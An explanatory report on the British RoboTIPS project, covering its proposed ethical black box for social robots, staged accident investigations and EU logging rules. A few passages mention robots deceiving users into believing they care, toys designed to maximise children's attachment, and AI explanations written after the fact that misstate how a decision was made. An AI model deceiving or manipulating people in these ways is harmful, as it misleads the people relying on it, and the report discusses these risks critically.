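# RoboTIPS proposals for accountability and regulation of autonomous robots and AI

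## What was RoboTIPS, and why did it tie public trust to accountability?

RoboTIPS was a British research project on accidents involving social robots, which work among people and interact with them. Its team explained the problem with a fictional case in which an older woman who lives with a care robot falls. A neighbour later finds her on the floor and the robot wandering about, having never raised the alarm. Her family wants to know why. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) point out that they would depend entirely on the manufacturer's goodwill to find out.

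The RoboTIPS team wanted all robots, and some AI systems, to carry an "ethical black box", a recorder modelled on an aircraft's flight data recorder. Independent investigators would use the recordings after an accident. The team also claimed that people will accept robots only if somebody is accountable when the robots fail. Much of the policy case depends on that claim, which the team supported mainly with an analogy to air travel.

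### The project and its people

Marina Jirotka, professor of human centred computing at Oxford, led RoboTIPS with co-investigator Alan Winfield, who held a chair in robot ethics at the University of the West of England. According to the project's website, RoboTIPS, it ran from March 2019 to February 2024 and was funded by an Established Career Fellowship from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public research funder. Jirotka came to computing from anthropology and psychology. In one early study, according to the University of Oxford's profile *Marina Jirotka, Professor of Human Centred Computing*, she watched how traders worked in financial trading rooms while British Telecom was developing voice recognition for them. RoboTIPS reflected some of that training, as the team studied both what a robot should record and how people question witnesses and piece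 together an account of an accident.

The project was also meant as an example of responsible innovation, which Winfield and colleagues define as a set of good practices for ensuring that research and innovation benefit society and the environment. In the EPSRC's version, researchers anticipate the effects of their work, reflect on its purposes, engage people outside the research community, and act on what they learn by changing the direction of the work. RoboTIPS began with anticipation, which shaped the rest of the project. As Webb, Jirotka and colleagues recount in *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots*, the team foresaw harmful encounters between people and robots, expected these to damage public trust, and looked for an industry that the public already trusted, choosing aviation.

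The main proposals appeared over five years, and the first two came out before the project began. *The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, July 2017) proposed the recorder. *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence* (Winfield and Jirotka, October 2018) gave the fullest statement of the argument about trust. The framework for investigating accidents followed in 2020. The team presented a draft open standard for the recorder at a conference in Seoul in July 2022, according to RoboTIPS's *Publications and useful links*. The fellowship therefore started from the assumption that trust and accountability were linked. Its experiments staged mock accidents to test whether investigators could work out what a robot had done, not whether the public would trust robots more as a result.

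### The argument from air travel

Concern about public trust in robotics predates RoboTIPS. In 2010 the EPSRC and its sister council for the arts and humanities convened a workshop where Winfield, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and others drafted five principles of robotics. In *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, Bryson (2016) recalls that the initiative came from a concern that the British public might reject robotics as it had rejected genetically modified food, and that participants heard this would severely threaten the British economy.

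By 2018 Winfield and Jirotka had turned the worry into an argument, which runs roughly as follows.

1. Robots and AI could bring large benefits, but society will not get them unless the public trusts the technology.
2. People generally trust a technology that brings benefits, is safe and well regulated, and is subject to robust investigation when accidents happen.
3. Airliners are the example. People trust them partly because they know that the industry is highly regulated and has an outstanding safety record, and that investigators look into crashes in public view.
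4. Robots therefore need similar arrangements. For driverless cars, this might mean a regulator like Britain's Civil Aviation Authority and a counterpart to its Air Accidents Investigation Branch.

The RoboTIPS argument for public trust relies on the same precedent as the EPSRC's, the European rejection of genetically modified food in the 1990s. The argument also went to Parliament more than once. An all-party group of members held a roundtable on the recorder with the RoboTIPS team. Policy Connect, which organised it, published a notice titled *How can we embed ethics, trust and transparency in social robots*, which repeats the warning that without public assurance people may reject the technology and waste its benefits.

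Winfield and Jirotka's general statement about what people trust has less support than its place in the argument would suggest. They make it twice and cite no study either time. In their introduction, the conditions for trust are benefits, safety and good regulation; they add investigation only later, when they discuss airliners. The same sentence appears almost word for word, again without a citation, in *From Ethics to Regulation and Governance*, evidence that Winfield sent to a parliamentary committee in May 2016. There he raised the idea of an accident investigation branch for driverless cars as a question. Two years later, he and Jirotka called it a reasonable suggestion.

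Winfield and Jirotka think that air crash investigations serve two purposes. They make flying safer, since each one can lead to a repair or a new procedure, and they help the public put a disaster behind it. Winfield and Jirotka describe investigations as "social processes of reconstruction" that people must see as impartial, and which keep a crash from permanently damaging aviation's reputation. Jirotka is a little more cautious in *Responsible Robotics*, a blog post for the Bavarian research institute bidt. She suggests that trust in air travel is "in part" linked to how aviation is governed, and adds that the industry had enjoyed public trust "until recently at least".

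Accountability here means that identifiable people or organisations must explain what their system did and answer for it. Winfield and colleagues gave the clearest reason for tying trust to accountability in 2020, when they noted in passing that trust in robotics is, to be precise, trust in the people, companies and institutions that design, operate and regulate robots. If that is right, people need more than a well-behaved machine. They also need to know who is responsible for it and what those people will do after a failure. The EPSRC principles had already stated that humans, not robots, are the responsible agents, and that it should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot. The recorder is "not the arbiter of truth", as Jirotka says in her Oxford profile, but it supplies evidence for holding people accountable.

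### Five pillars, and what they leave out

Winfield and Jirotka call the wider programme ethical governance, by which they mean processes, procedures, cultures and values that secure the highest standards of behaviour. They complain that organisations had published plenty of ethical principles, ten sets by December 2017 on their count, with little sign of anyone practising them. So they list five things that they would expect of a company that claims to govern itself ethically:

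- It publishes a code of conduct and gives staff a safe way to raise concerns.
- It trains everyone in ethics and responsible innovation.
- It practises responsible innovation, which includes assessing the ethical risks of every new product and acting on the results.
- It is open about how it does all this, for instance by naming the members of its ethics board.
- It really values ethical governance, and does not use it as a smokescreen for what it values more, such as returns to shareholders.

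The authors admit that it is hard to show evidence for the last of these. A bigger difficulty is that companies apply all five to themselves. None requires a recorder or an outside investigator, although the paper argues for both elsewhere. In the care-robot case, the five pillars would make the manufacturer more inclined to help the family, but the family would still depend on its goodwill.

Winfield and Jirotka say that there is no formula for building trust, and they call ethical governance "necessary but not sufficient" for it. That is still a strong claim. If governance is necessary for trust, and trust is necessary for the benefits, then a badly governed technology should not gain much public acceptance.

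### Answering for failures or disclaiming them

A manufacturer worried about failures can also limit its responsibility in advance. The terms of use for a care robot, for example, might state that the company accepts no liability for a fall that the robot misses. Comparing this approach with the RoboTIPS proposals helps to show what they would require of a company, but the comparison is an interpretation and not the team's own. Jirotka raises related concerns in two sources, though neither mentions disclaimers or terms of use. In a Capgemini interview, *The need for responsible autonomous systems*, she criticises "ethics washing", the appearance of ethical commitment without the work, and says that uneven transparency across sectors makes it very difficult to apportion responsibility after an incident. The abstract of her 2022 lecture, Birkbeck's *Andrew and Kathleen Booth Memorial Lecture*,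 describes a growing tension between profit and responsibility.

A disclaimer is meant to settle who bears the loss. It does not explain to the family why the robot failed to call for help, and it leaves everyone else who owns the same model exposed to the same fault. An investigation may find the fault, which the manufacturer can then correct. A company that opens its records also gives the family some reason to rely on its next product, whereas pointing to its terms amounts to telling them not to.

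Disclaimers can be useful. A plain warning that a robot cannot reliably detect falls could persuade a family to buy a separate alarm, which would do more good than any inquiry afterwards. The objection is to terms that use small print to withdraw promises made in advertising. EU product liability rules already restrict such terms by barring manufacturers from contracting out of their liability to people injured by a defective product.

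### Does accountability produce trust?

Winfield and Jirotka argued in 2018 that nobody could take public trust for granted, citing Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey. The share of respondents with a positive attitude to robots had fallen from 70% in 2012 to 64% in 2014. In the 2014 survey, 82% of people with experience of robots viewed them positively, compared with 60% of people without it, and 89% of respondents thought the technology needed careful management. These figures predate the spread of chatbots, and two surveys are weak evidence of a trend.

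More recent evidence counts against the idea that benefits must wait for trust, because people evidently adopt some technologies while still doubting them. Researchers at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, report that 66% intentionally use AI regularly. Only 46% are willing to trust it, according to the university's summary, which The New Times carried as *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*. If both figures describe the same respondents, at least one person in five uses AI regularly without being willing to trust it.

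The claim may still hold for the kind of robots RoboTIPS had in mind. Leaving a frail parent alone with a machine is a much larger commitment than trying a free chatbot, and a family that doubts the machine can decide not to buy it. The Melbourne survey was about AI, not care robots, so it can't establish whether the claim holds for them. It does give the team some support, since 70% of respondents believed that AI needs regulation, but it doesn't show whether regulation would make people more trusting.

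Whether people trust the regulator also matters. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts average trust in governments to regulate AI at 54%, with Singapore at 81%. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. An investigation branch that people don't trust cannot make them trust robots, and the same institution might reassure people in one country but not in another.

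Aviation has strict certification, public investigations and an excellent safety record, so the airline example cannot show which of them leads passengers to trust flying. Passengers may know little about investigators and a good deal about how rarely airliners crash. If so, investigations build trust only slowly, by making flying safer over decades, and setting up an investigation branch would not bring the same trust to a new kind of robot with almost no safety record.

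One early case fits this doubt. In March 2018 an Uber test car in autonomous mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which also investigates American air crashes, investigated the death and issued a preliminary report that year. Webb and colleagues note that members of the public still attacked self-driving cars on test in Phoenix in response to the death. The investigation was close to what the team recommends, but it did not quickly reassure the public. A single case proves little, though, and the hostility might have been worse without the investigation.

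Investigations can also fail to bring closure. In June 1994 a Royal Air Force Chinook helicopter crashed on the Mull of Kintyre in Scotland, killing all 29 people on board. The official finding was gross negligence by the two pilots. *Official Truth, Applied Deconstruction and Post-Inquiry Sensemaking in the Mull of Kintyre* traces the 17-year campaign that overturned it. Because the RAF had investigated its own aircraft, the case is a stronger argument against self-investigation than against investigation in general. It seems to support Winfield and Jirotka's insistence that people must see the process as impartial.

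Jirotka calls it the project's "fundamental contention" that greater transparency about how technologies make decisions will increase trust in them, but openness about failures may reduce trust, at least for a time. In the same post she observes that one company's unacceptable conduct can harm a whole field, and an honest public report is one way people learn of such conduct. *Black boxes on wheels* (2021), a commentary from Jisc, which provides digital services to British universities, argues that seeing too much of the inside of a car may alarm people more than seeing too little, and that expert examiners with legal powers may reassure them more. This is opinion, not evidence, but it fits the RoboTIPS design because the recorder's data would go to investigators, who would have to explain it to everyone else.

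Finally, people can trust things that do not deserve it. In the Melbourne survey, 66% of respondents said they rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said they make mistakes in their work because of AI. Winfield and colleagues count over-trust among the harms a social robot can cause, along with deceiving users into believing that it cares for them. Because trust can be misplaced, it is a poor measure of whether the proposals work. A good investigator will sometimes find that a robot is worse than its owners thought, and their trust in it should then fall. The manufacturer could then repair the fault, making the next person who fell safer even if the public felt no better about robots.

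## What should a robot record, and does the record help investigators?

In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Winfield and Jirotka proposed that robots and autonomous systems should continuously record data from their sensors and about their internal state. They argued that this record would be critical to discovering how and why a robot caused an accident, and therefore to establishing who was responsible. In 2018 they set out the underlying principle that people should be able to find out why an autonomous system made any decision.

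Winfield (2019) made the strongest version of the proposal in *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, arguing that all robots, and some AIs, should carry a standard recorder "by law". Without one, he argued, it is more or less impossible to find out what a robot was doing just before an accident. Jirotka used nearly the same words in her post for bidt, but left out "by law". The legal requirement matters because a manufacturer that fears being sued has a reason not to collect evidence against itself, so a voluntary scheme might miss the companies whose robots most need investigating. Winfield did not say which AIs he had in mind, and the standard the team later drafted covers only social robots.

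There is some public support for making recording compulsory, at least for cars. *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour* (Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey about an imaginary case in which an empty self-driving car hits a girl called Molly and nobody else sees it. Of the respondents, 73% expected a ban on driving software that could not recall what had happened, and 12% did not.

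### What the recorder stores

Larger aircraft began to carry flight data recorders in 1958, and modern ones record more than 1,000 parameters. They typically keep the last 17 to 25 hours, while a car's event data recorder may keep as little as 30 seconds. Winfield and colleagues used Pepper, a humanoid robot with 25 sensors and 20 motors, to work out what a social robot's recorder would need to store. Their list includes camera images, sound, screen touches, and the robot's joint positions, speech, battery level, internet connection and location in the room. They also wanted the recorder to store the high-level decisions the robot's AI makes.

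Two years later, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) turned this into a draft standard in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*.

1. The robot's controller sends data to the recorder, which may be a piece of software or a separate device. Nothing flows back, so the recorder cannot interfere with the robot.
2. One "meta data" record identifies the robot and its manufacturer, and gives contact details for a responsible person.
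3. One "data data" record works as an index, with the number of operational records and the dates and times of the oldest and newest.
4. "Robot data" records make up the rest. They can hold motor commands, sensor readings, images, sound, the user's commands, the robot's replies and its decisions, all with the date and time.
5. Once the storage is full, each new robot data record overwrites the oldest one.

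By default the recorder samples movement and short-range sensors every 2 seconds and takes a camera frame every 10 seconds or less often. It logs user commands whenever they occur. The team also hopes that a robot could use its recorder to answer a user who asks "Why did you just do that?", but concedes in a footnote that this would break the one-way rule.

Each decision has a numerical code and a space for a reason. In the draft's example, a small wheeled robot turns left and records "obstacle detected" as the reason. Winfield explained in Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021) that the meaning of the codes would depend on the robot and its use. Investigators would therefore need the manufacturer's key to read them. The reason may also be left blank.

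Every field for sensors, motors and decisions is optional. An operational record must contain only its label, its size, the date and time, the robot's own clock time, and a checksum. A manufacturer could therefore comply while recording almost nothing about what its robot did. Some flexibility makes sense, since a robot without a microphone cannot record sound, but the standard could have required each robot to log every sensor it has. In 2020 the team expected separate standards for cars, healthcare robots and toys, which might have set stricter minimum requirements.

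The draft also sets no minimum period for keeping data and no procedure for freezing the record after an accident. In the care-robot case, the robot was still wandering when the paramedics arrived. If its recorder had held only an hour of data, the robot might have overwritten the record of the fall before anybody switched it off. The sampling rate could also be too low to capture a collision, because a robot can bump into someone and back away in less than 2 seconds.

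A rough calculation, not made by the team, suggests that storage need not be the obstacle. The draft's example of a camera frame takes up 307,200 bytes. One frame every 10 seconds makes 8,640 frames a day, or about 2.65 gigabytes. Under the draft, the recorder stores images as hexadecimal text, which needs two characters for every byte and so doubles the daily total to about 5.3 gigabytes. A 64-gigabyte memory card would hold about 12 days of frames from one camera. The frames would probably take up less space than this, since 307,200 is also the number of pixels in a 640-by-480 image, and compression would normally shrink such an image well below one byte per pixel.

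### Tampering and privacy

Each record ends with a checksum, a short code that a program calculates from the record's contents. If the contents change by accident, the code no longer matches. But Winfield and colleagues specify a non-cryptographic checksum, so anyone who deliberately alters a record can calculate a new code to match. The checksum therefore doesn't prevent or reveal tampering. In this early draft, they had not yet chosen the formula, and they describe a 64-bit code but leave room for only 32 bits.

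Tampering is a serious worry because the company that builds the recorder may also have the most to lose from its contents. A digital signature would help if the manufacturer had no access to the signing key, and so would sending regular copies to an outside body. Salvini and colleagues note that UK courts presume a computer was working properly when it produced data, and that anyone who wants to challenge this needs an expert, whom a family might not be able to afford.

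Privacy is harder to solve, particularly in a home. The log that Winfield and colleagues imagined for the care-robot case includes where the resident and anyone else in her flat were over 24 hours. Keri Grieman, a researcher on the project, writes in *We need to investigate when robots cause accidents* that the recorder could hold voice, images or even brainwave activity. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* (Salvini, Reinmund and colleagues, 2023) examines the effects of data protection law, among other difficulties, in case studies that cover social care. Yet the 2022 draft has no rules on encryption, consent or who may read the data.

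Overwriting old recordings gives users some privacy, but it can also destroy evidence. Another option is to store less revealing data, such as the robot's conclusion that "the user is sitting down", and discard the image that led to it. But if the user was actually lying on the floor, an investigator would need that image to find the mistake. A better compromise may be to keep detailed data for a short time, encrypt it, and allow access only after an accident.

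Even if a robot records useful data, investigators might not get it. Salvini and colleagues recall that Apple refused to unlock the iPhone of one of the killers in the 2015 San Bernardino attack, and that Amazon refused in 2017 to give police recordings from a murder suspect's Echo speaker. Both were criminal cases, but a robot manufacturer could make the same argument about its customers' privacy, and withholding the data might also serve its own interests.

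### Three staged accidents

The team first tried out its ideas on a fictional accident. In the full version of the care-robot story, Winfield and colleagues have the resident, Rose, fall from a chair while reaching into a high cupboard. The robot's log doesn't record her fall, but it shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub for the flat's sensors, that its own sensors were producing errors, and that it had been asking aloud for help with the connection. A cleaner has already told the investigators that she regularly wipes the robot with disinfectant, which probably damaged its sensors. The story shows how a log and a witness could each supply part of the explanation, but the team invented both the log and the testimony.

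Staging an accident is a better test, because the team knows what happened and the investigators do not. *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) sets out the plan for the first one. Volunteers would play the neighbour and the paramedic without knowing about the accident beforehand, and nobody from the project would serve as an investigator. The pandemic then closed the laboratory, and in the meantime the team tried interviewing role-playing witnesses remotely. *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics* (Webb, Dumitru and colleagues, 2021) describes this method.

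A pilot finally took place in Bristol in April 2022. *Our first mock social robot accident and investigation* (Winfield, 2022) reports that colleagues from the laboratory played the parts and two colleagues from Oxford, one of them Grieman, investigated. The investigators correctly worked out the robot's role from its data and from testimony that was "not always reliable".

The full version followed in July 2022. RoboTIPS (2025) reports that five volunteers acted out the accident with a Pepper robot, which followed a preset program. An expert in accident investigation and an expert in robot safety then inspected the scene, questioned the witnesses and examined the logs. They, too, correctly deduced the robot's role in the accident.

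The second case, in June 2023, involved a girl who became so attached to her robot dog that it caused her stress. A software virus had changed the dog's behaviour. For ethical and practical reasons, the team staged only the investigation, and presumably prepared the log for it. The investigators used the log and the witnesses to find the cause of the misbehaviour.

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) gives a much fuller account of the third case, from February 2024. A warehouse worker, Paul, wore a powered suit that helped him lift boxes. He got into a scuffle with his supervisor, Mike, who fell and hurt his back. Paul then went back to work alone, against his manager's advice, and a box fell on his face. The suit recorded 12 values every second. Six came from sensors on his arm muscles and from the signals that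 activated the elbow motors, and the other six covered the position, turning force and temperature of the elbows.

The two investigators concluded with high confidence that the suit had lost power, because all the values in the log had dropped to zero. They were right. The team had cut the power deliberately, though for safety they did not do it while the volunteer was moving a box. The investigators were much less sure about the scuffle. Mike said that Paul had used the suit's strength to push him, and Paul denied it. The log showed no movement of the suit's arms at the time, which supported Paul, but a fault that day had kept the muscle-sensor data out of the recorder. The investigators could not tell whether Paul had pushed Mike or Mike had tripped.

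### How much did the recorder contribute?

The exoskeleton case does not really establish Winfield and colleagues' conclusion that the recorder played a critical role. In the scenario, Paul had already told the investigators that the suit stopped responding and that he could not raise his hands to protect his face. The paramedic had found the suit too stiff to move Paul's arm. A competent investigator might well have suspected a power failure from these accounts alone.

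The zeros are also weaker evidence of a power loss than the paper suggests when it calls them "clear and unambiguous". They could mean either that the robot had failed or that the recorder had. The discussion afterwards led the team to recommend adding a regular "heartbeat" signal to show that the robot was switched on and working. Without one, the log's credibility depended partly on witnesses, even though the log was supposed to make up for unreliable witnesses.

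As far as its accounts show, the team never compared investigators who had both the witnesses and the log with investigators who had only the witnesses, which is the obvious way to measure the recorder's value. It ran each full case once, with two investigators, so even a perfect score would be little evidence of how often a recorder helps. The team accepts that its method lacks the strict repeatability expected of an experiment, but replies that the same is true of any study with real robots and real people. That is a fair defence of the staging, but it doesn't explain why there was no comparison group, which would have needed only two more volunteers and the same witnesses.

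The investigators were not always independent. Carl Macrae, a leading authority on accident investigation, led the exoskeleton inquiry. He had also co-written the team's 2020 framework for such inquiries and the protocol that barred project researchers from investigating. He did not know the scenario beforehand, so his involvement need not have affected his answer, but he knew the team's methods better than an outsider would. The range of robots was also narrower than planned. Winfield had promised a driverless-car accident in 2019, and the exoskeleton seems to have replaced it.

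The practical lessons are probably more useful than the scores. The exoskeleton investigators found the muscle-sensor and control data hard to understand, and wanted software that could plot it or play it back. They thought they should have read the log before the interviews so they could ask better questions. But they also saw a danger in starting with the log, because it can be persuasive while recording only part of what happened.

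### Psychological harm and opaque decisions

Psychological harm may be harder to see in a log than a power failure. A toy dog's recorder can store what the dog did, but a child's dependence on the dog may grow over months, and the recorder may have overwritten the first weeks by the time a parent notices. There may also be no malfunction to find. In the staged case, the investigators had a technical cause, a virus. If a company had instead designed its toy to make children as attached as possible, the log would show the toy working normally. Investigators would have to look at the company's design choices, which the toy's recorder would not contain.

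Witnesses can complicate such cases too. Investigators interviewed for RoboTIPS said that people describe social robots much as they describe people or animals, for instance as shy. Salvini and colleagues point out that it would be surprising to hear a flight crew call its control system "a bit aggressive". Witnesses may also act on such beliefs, for example by doing something because they think the robot wants them to. A log should help by showing what the robot actually did.

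A robot that follows written rules can log the rule it applied, such as turning left when there is an obstacle on the right. A neural network usually has no such rule to log, because it reaches its decisions through calculations with a huge number of learned values. A language model could write a plausible reason into the record, but Salvini and colleagues warn that an explanation produced afterwards may not accurately reflect how the system made its decision. They also worry that judges and investigators may believe a robot's account too readily, because people tend to trust machines over human witnesses. They recommend that investigators always be able to extract the raw data, and that no investigation rest on a robot's evidence alone.

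Raw data can be useful even when nobody understands the model and the robot can't explain its decision. With the exact inputs and software version, investigators could run the system again, change one input at a time and see whether the decision changes. If a care robot ignores a fall in dim light but its software responds when they brighten the image, they have learned something the manufacturer can act on.

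The 2022 draft does not guarantee that they could do this. The robot's version number is optional, and the draft has no dedicated field for the version of an AI model, which a company might update remotely every few weeks. A camera frame saved every 10 seconds may not be the one the robot acted on. Grieman describes the recorder as built to capture all the information a robot acts on. That is a better goal for neural networks than the draft's sampling, but it would need far more storage and intrude further on people's privacy.

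When a system has several AI agents, perhaps working for different companies, investigators also have to work out what each one contributed. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes an audit record for these systems and presents it as a successor to the ethical black box. The record is meant to log what the agents did and attribute outcomes to particular agents. This goes beyond the RoboTIPS recorder, which stores evidence and leaves the analysis to people.

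### From a draft to a standard

Winfield was also involved in a broader standard on transparency, which the engineering body IEEE adopted as IEEE 7001-2021. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which treats transparency as measurable and testable. It defines separate levels, from 0 (no transparency) up to 5, for five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certification agencies, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A company can choose a target level for each group when it designs a robot, and an assessor can later check whether the robot meets it.

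IEEE 7001 has separate scales for users and accident investigators because the two groups need different information. A care robot that can explain why it came into the kitchen might do well on the users' scale, but if it kept no record, it would be of little help to someone investigating a fall. Separate ratings make it harder for a company to pass off a friendly explanation as evidence. However, the standard is voluntary, and a company may aim for a low level.

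The ethical black box has not progressed as far. In Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), Winfield called the draft incomplete because it covered only the data and its format, and he promised further versions. The team presented it to robotics experts and policymakers at the parliamentary roundtable, according to the Responsible Technology Institute's *The open standard on the ethical black box for robots*. The project's list of publications includes no second draft, and there is no public sign that a manufacturer or standards body has adopted the first.

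## How far does the law already require such records?

No law requires an ethical black box, but the European Union has begun to require records from some AI systems, machines and cars. The rules cover parts of what the RoboTIPS team wanted. They mainly serve officials who check whether a product complies with the law, and most of the rules might not apply to a robot in a private home.

### Logs under the AI Act

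Apart from its bans, the EU AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit assessment or policing. Others are high-risk because they are products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, or safety components of those products, and an outside body must assess the product before it goes on sale.

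Three articles deal with logs:

1. Article 12 concerns design. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime.
2. Article 19 requires the provider, which develops the system and places it on the market, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
3. Article 26(6) gives the deployer, which uses the system professionally, the same duty for the logs under its own control.

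Other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, can change the six-month minimum.

The Act leaves most of what the logs must contain open. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a copy of the full text, the logs should help to identify situations in which the system may become dangerous or change substantially, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let deployers monitor the system in use. The Act sets a fixed minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, one company's unfinished compliance guide, wrongly gives a similar list as the minimum for high-risk systems in general.

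Article 12 does not require a system to record why it made a decision. Article 86 lets people ask a deployer to explain some decisions that significantly affect them, but it covers only Annex III uses, and the deployer can prepare the explanation after the decision.

Article 12 also applies only to systems, so it does not require logging for a general-purpose model, the kind behind a chatbot, on its own. If a company builds such a model into a high-risk system, that system must be able to log events. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, the company and the model's supplier must also agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs to comply.

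The table compares these duties with the team's 2022 draft standard.

| | Ethical black box | AI Act logs |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Finding out what a robot did before an accident | Identifying risks and monitoring the system in use |
| Systems covered | Social robots | High-risk AI systems, whether or not they are robots |
| Content | Sensor data, commands and decisions, almost all optional | Relevant events, with a fixed minimum only for remote biometric identification |
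| Reasons for decisions | A field that may stay blank | No requirement |
| Retention | Until new records overwrite the old | At least six months |
| Who holds the data | The robot or an attached device | The provider and the deployer, each for the logs it controls |
| Who may read it | Intended for accident investigators, but with no access rules | Authorities, on a reasoned request |

The Act has stronger retention requirements, but the recorder would usually hold more detail. Keeping such detailed records for as long as the Act requires would be expensive. At the rate in the draft standard's example, six months of camera frames from one robot would fill nearly a terabyte.

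More machine data would not always help either. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical logs of inputs, outputs and errors miss failures in how people and AI work together, such as confusion over who should act. In the care-robot case, an error log would show the lost connection, but not whether anybody heard the robot's call for help or thought it was their job to respond.

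### When the duties start

The logging duties were originally due to apply in August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for Annex I products. The European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

A manufacturer that has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the start date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A care robot launched in July 2028 could stay on sale for years without a log. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The Commission can limit Articles 12 and 19 for products whose own safety laws offer equivalent protection.

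Under one of the amendments, the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, can now order a company to keep data that the Office needs to check compliance, which would be useful after an accident. The power covers only systems that the Office supervises. These are mainly systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and they exclude AI related to Annex I products. The Office could therefore order a company to keep a chatbot's logs, but not those of a care robot sold as a medical device.

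Companies also lack a finished standard for what a good log contains. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which will set out common requirements and an information model for logging events. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that it had reached the final-draft stage. Its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was at an earlier stage. The European standard matters more legally, because a company that follows a harmonised European standard can presume that it complies with the Act. CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry for *prEN 18229-1* gives a publication date of 30 May 2027. Even if the European standards bodies meet that date, companies will have only about six months before the first duties begin.

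### Machines and cars

Many robots count as machinery, which the July amendments largely removed from the AI Act. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. The EU specified that these requirements must reflect Articles 12 and 19, but did not include Article 26. An employer that uses a high-risk machine may therefore have no duty to keep its logs, even though the manufacturer does.

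The machinery rules already contain recording duties of their own, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). They become mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023), a white paper from an automation company. There are two main duties:

- A machine with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", which broadly means one that learns, must be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of its software-based safety systems. The machine must retain this data for one year.
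- Machinery in general must be able to keep a log of interventions, and of the versions of safety software uploaded after sale, for five years after each upload.

The one-year rule is closer to the ethical black box than anything in the AI Act is, because it concerns how the machine makes decisions. The five-year rule requires more than the team's draft, which makes the robot's version number optional. But both records exist "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The regulation gives neither accident investigators nor injured people a right to see them.

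The European Union also wants autonomous machines, where relevant, to tell their operators what they are going to do and why. This resembles the team's hope that robots could explain their actions to users, but the machines would explain themselves before acting and would not have to save the explanation.

Cars have the most established recorders. Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 has required an event data recorder in all new cars sold in the EU since July 2024. It stores speed, braking and the state of the safety systems around the time of a collision, and the driver cannot switch it off. National authorities may obtain the data only for accident research and analysis, and the recorder must not store anything that identifies the individual car or its owner. The data is therefore more useful for making cars safer than for holding anyone accountable.

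Under UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, automated cars must also log when the system is switched on or off and when it asks the driver to take over. Investigators can use this log to work out who was in control, but not why the system failed to brake. Germany's Road Traffic Act adds two rules that could be adopted for the ethical black box. Data on who was in control is normally deleted after six months, but is kept for three years after an accident. The car's owner must also arrange for the data to be released to people who need it for a legal claim arising from the accident.

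### Applying the rules to three robots

The logging rules for a care robot depend largely on what its manufacturer says it is for. A robot with a medical purpose may be a medical device, and its AI may be high-risk if an outside body must assess the robot. If so, from August 2028 the manufacturer and any care company using a new model would each have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. A robot sold as a companion or domestic help might instead be machinery or a household appliance. The machinery regulation excludes household appliances that fall under EU electrical or radio equipment rules, so an appliance might not need a log.

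The amended AI Act treats AI as a safety component if its failure would endanger health, but not if it is used only for convenience. A fall detector could qualify, but the robot would also have to be a product that needs outside assessment for health or safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines on classifying high-risk systems were still in draft in July 2026, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

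The family in the original case could be left without a log even if the care robot were high-risk. Family members are not deployers, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use, and the manufacturer may not control a log stored only inside the robot. In that case, the robot would have to be able to record events, but nobody would have to keep the record. The machinery regulation might not help, since it deals mainly with dangers from the machine itself. Its one-year record would include a decision to stop before hitting someone, but might not include a failure to notice that someone had fallen.

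A toy robot would probably have to keep even fewer records. EU toy safety law is among the laws in Annex I, but a toy is not high-risk on this ground unless it needs outside assessment, and manufacturers can often assess their own toys against harmonised standards. If the robot dog from the staged investigation fell under Article 12, its manufacturer would still have some freedom to decide which events to log, and might not log a gradual change in how the child behaved towards the dog.

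The workplace exoskeleton is the clearest case, because a powered suit with moving parts fits the definition of machinery. Suits placed on the market from 20 January 2027 will need the five-year log of interventions and software versions, but they will need the one-year record of safety decisions only if they have self-evolving behaviour as the regulation describes it. A suit that only responds to muscle signals, as the one in the staged accident seems to have done, probably does not have it. In that case, the regulation would not require a record of the arm positions and motor readings that the investigators relied on. If the suit's AI also evaluated workers' performance, it could count as an Annex III use, and the employer would then have to keep logs as a deployer.

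### What an injured person can obtain

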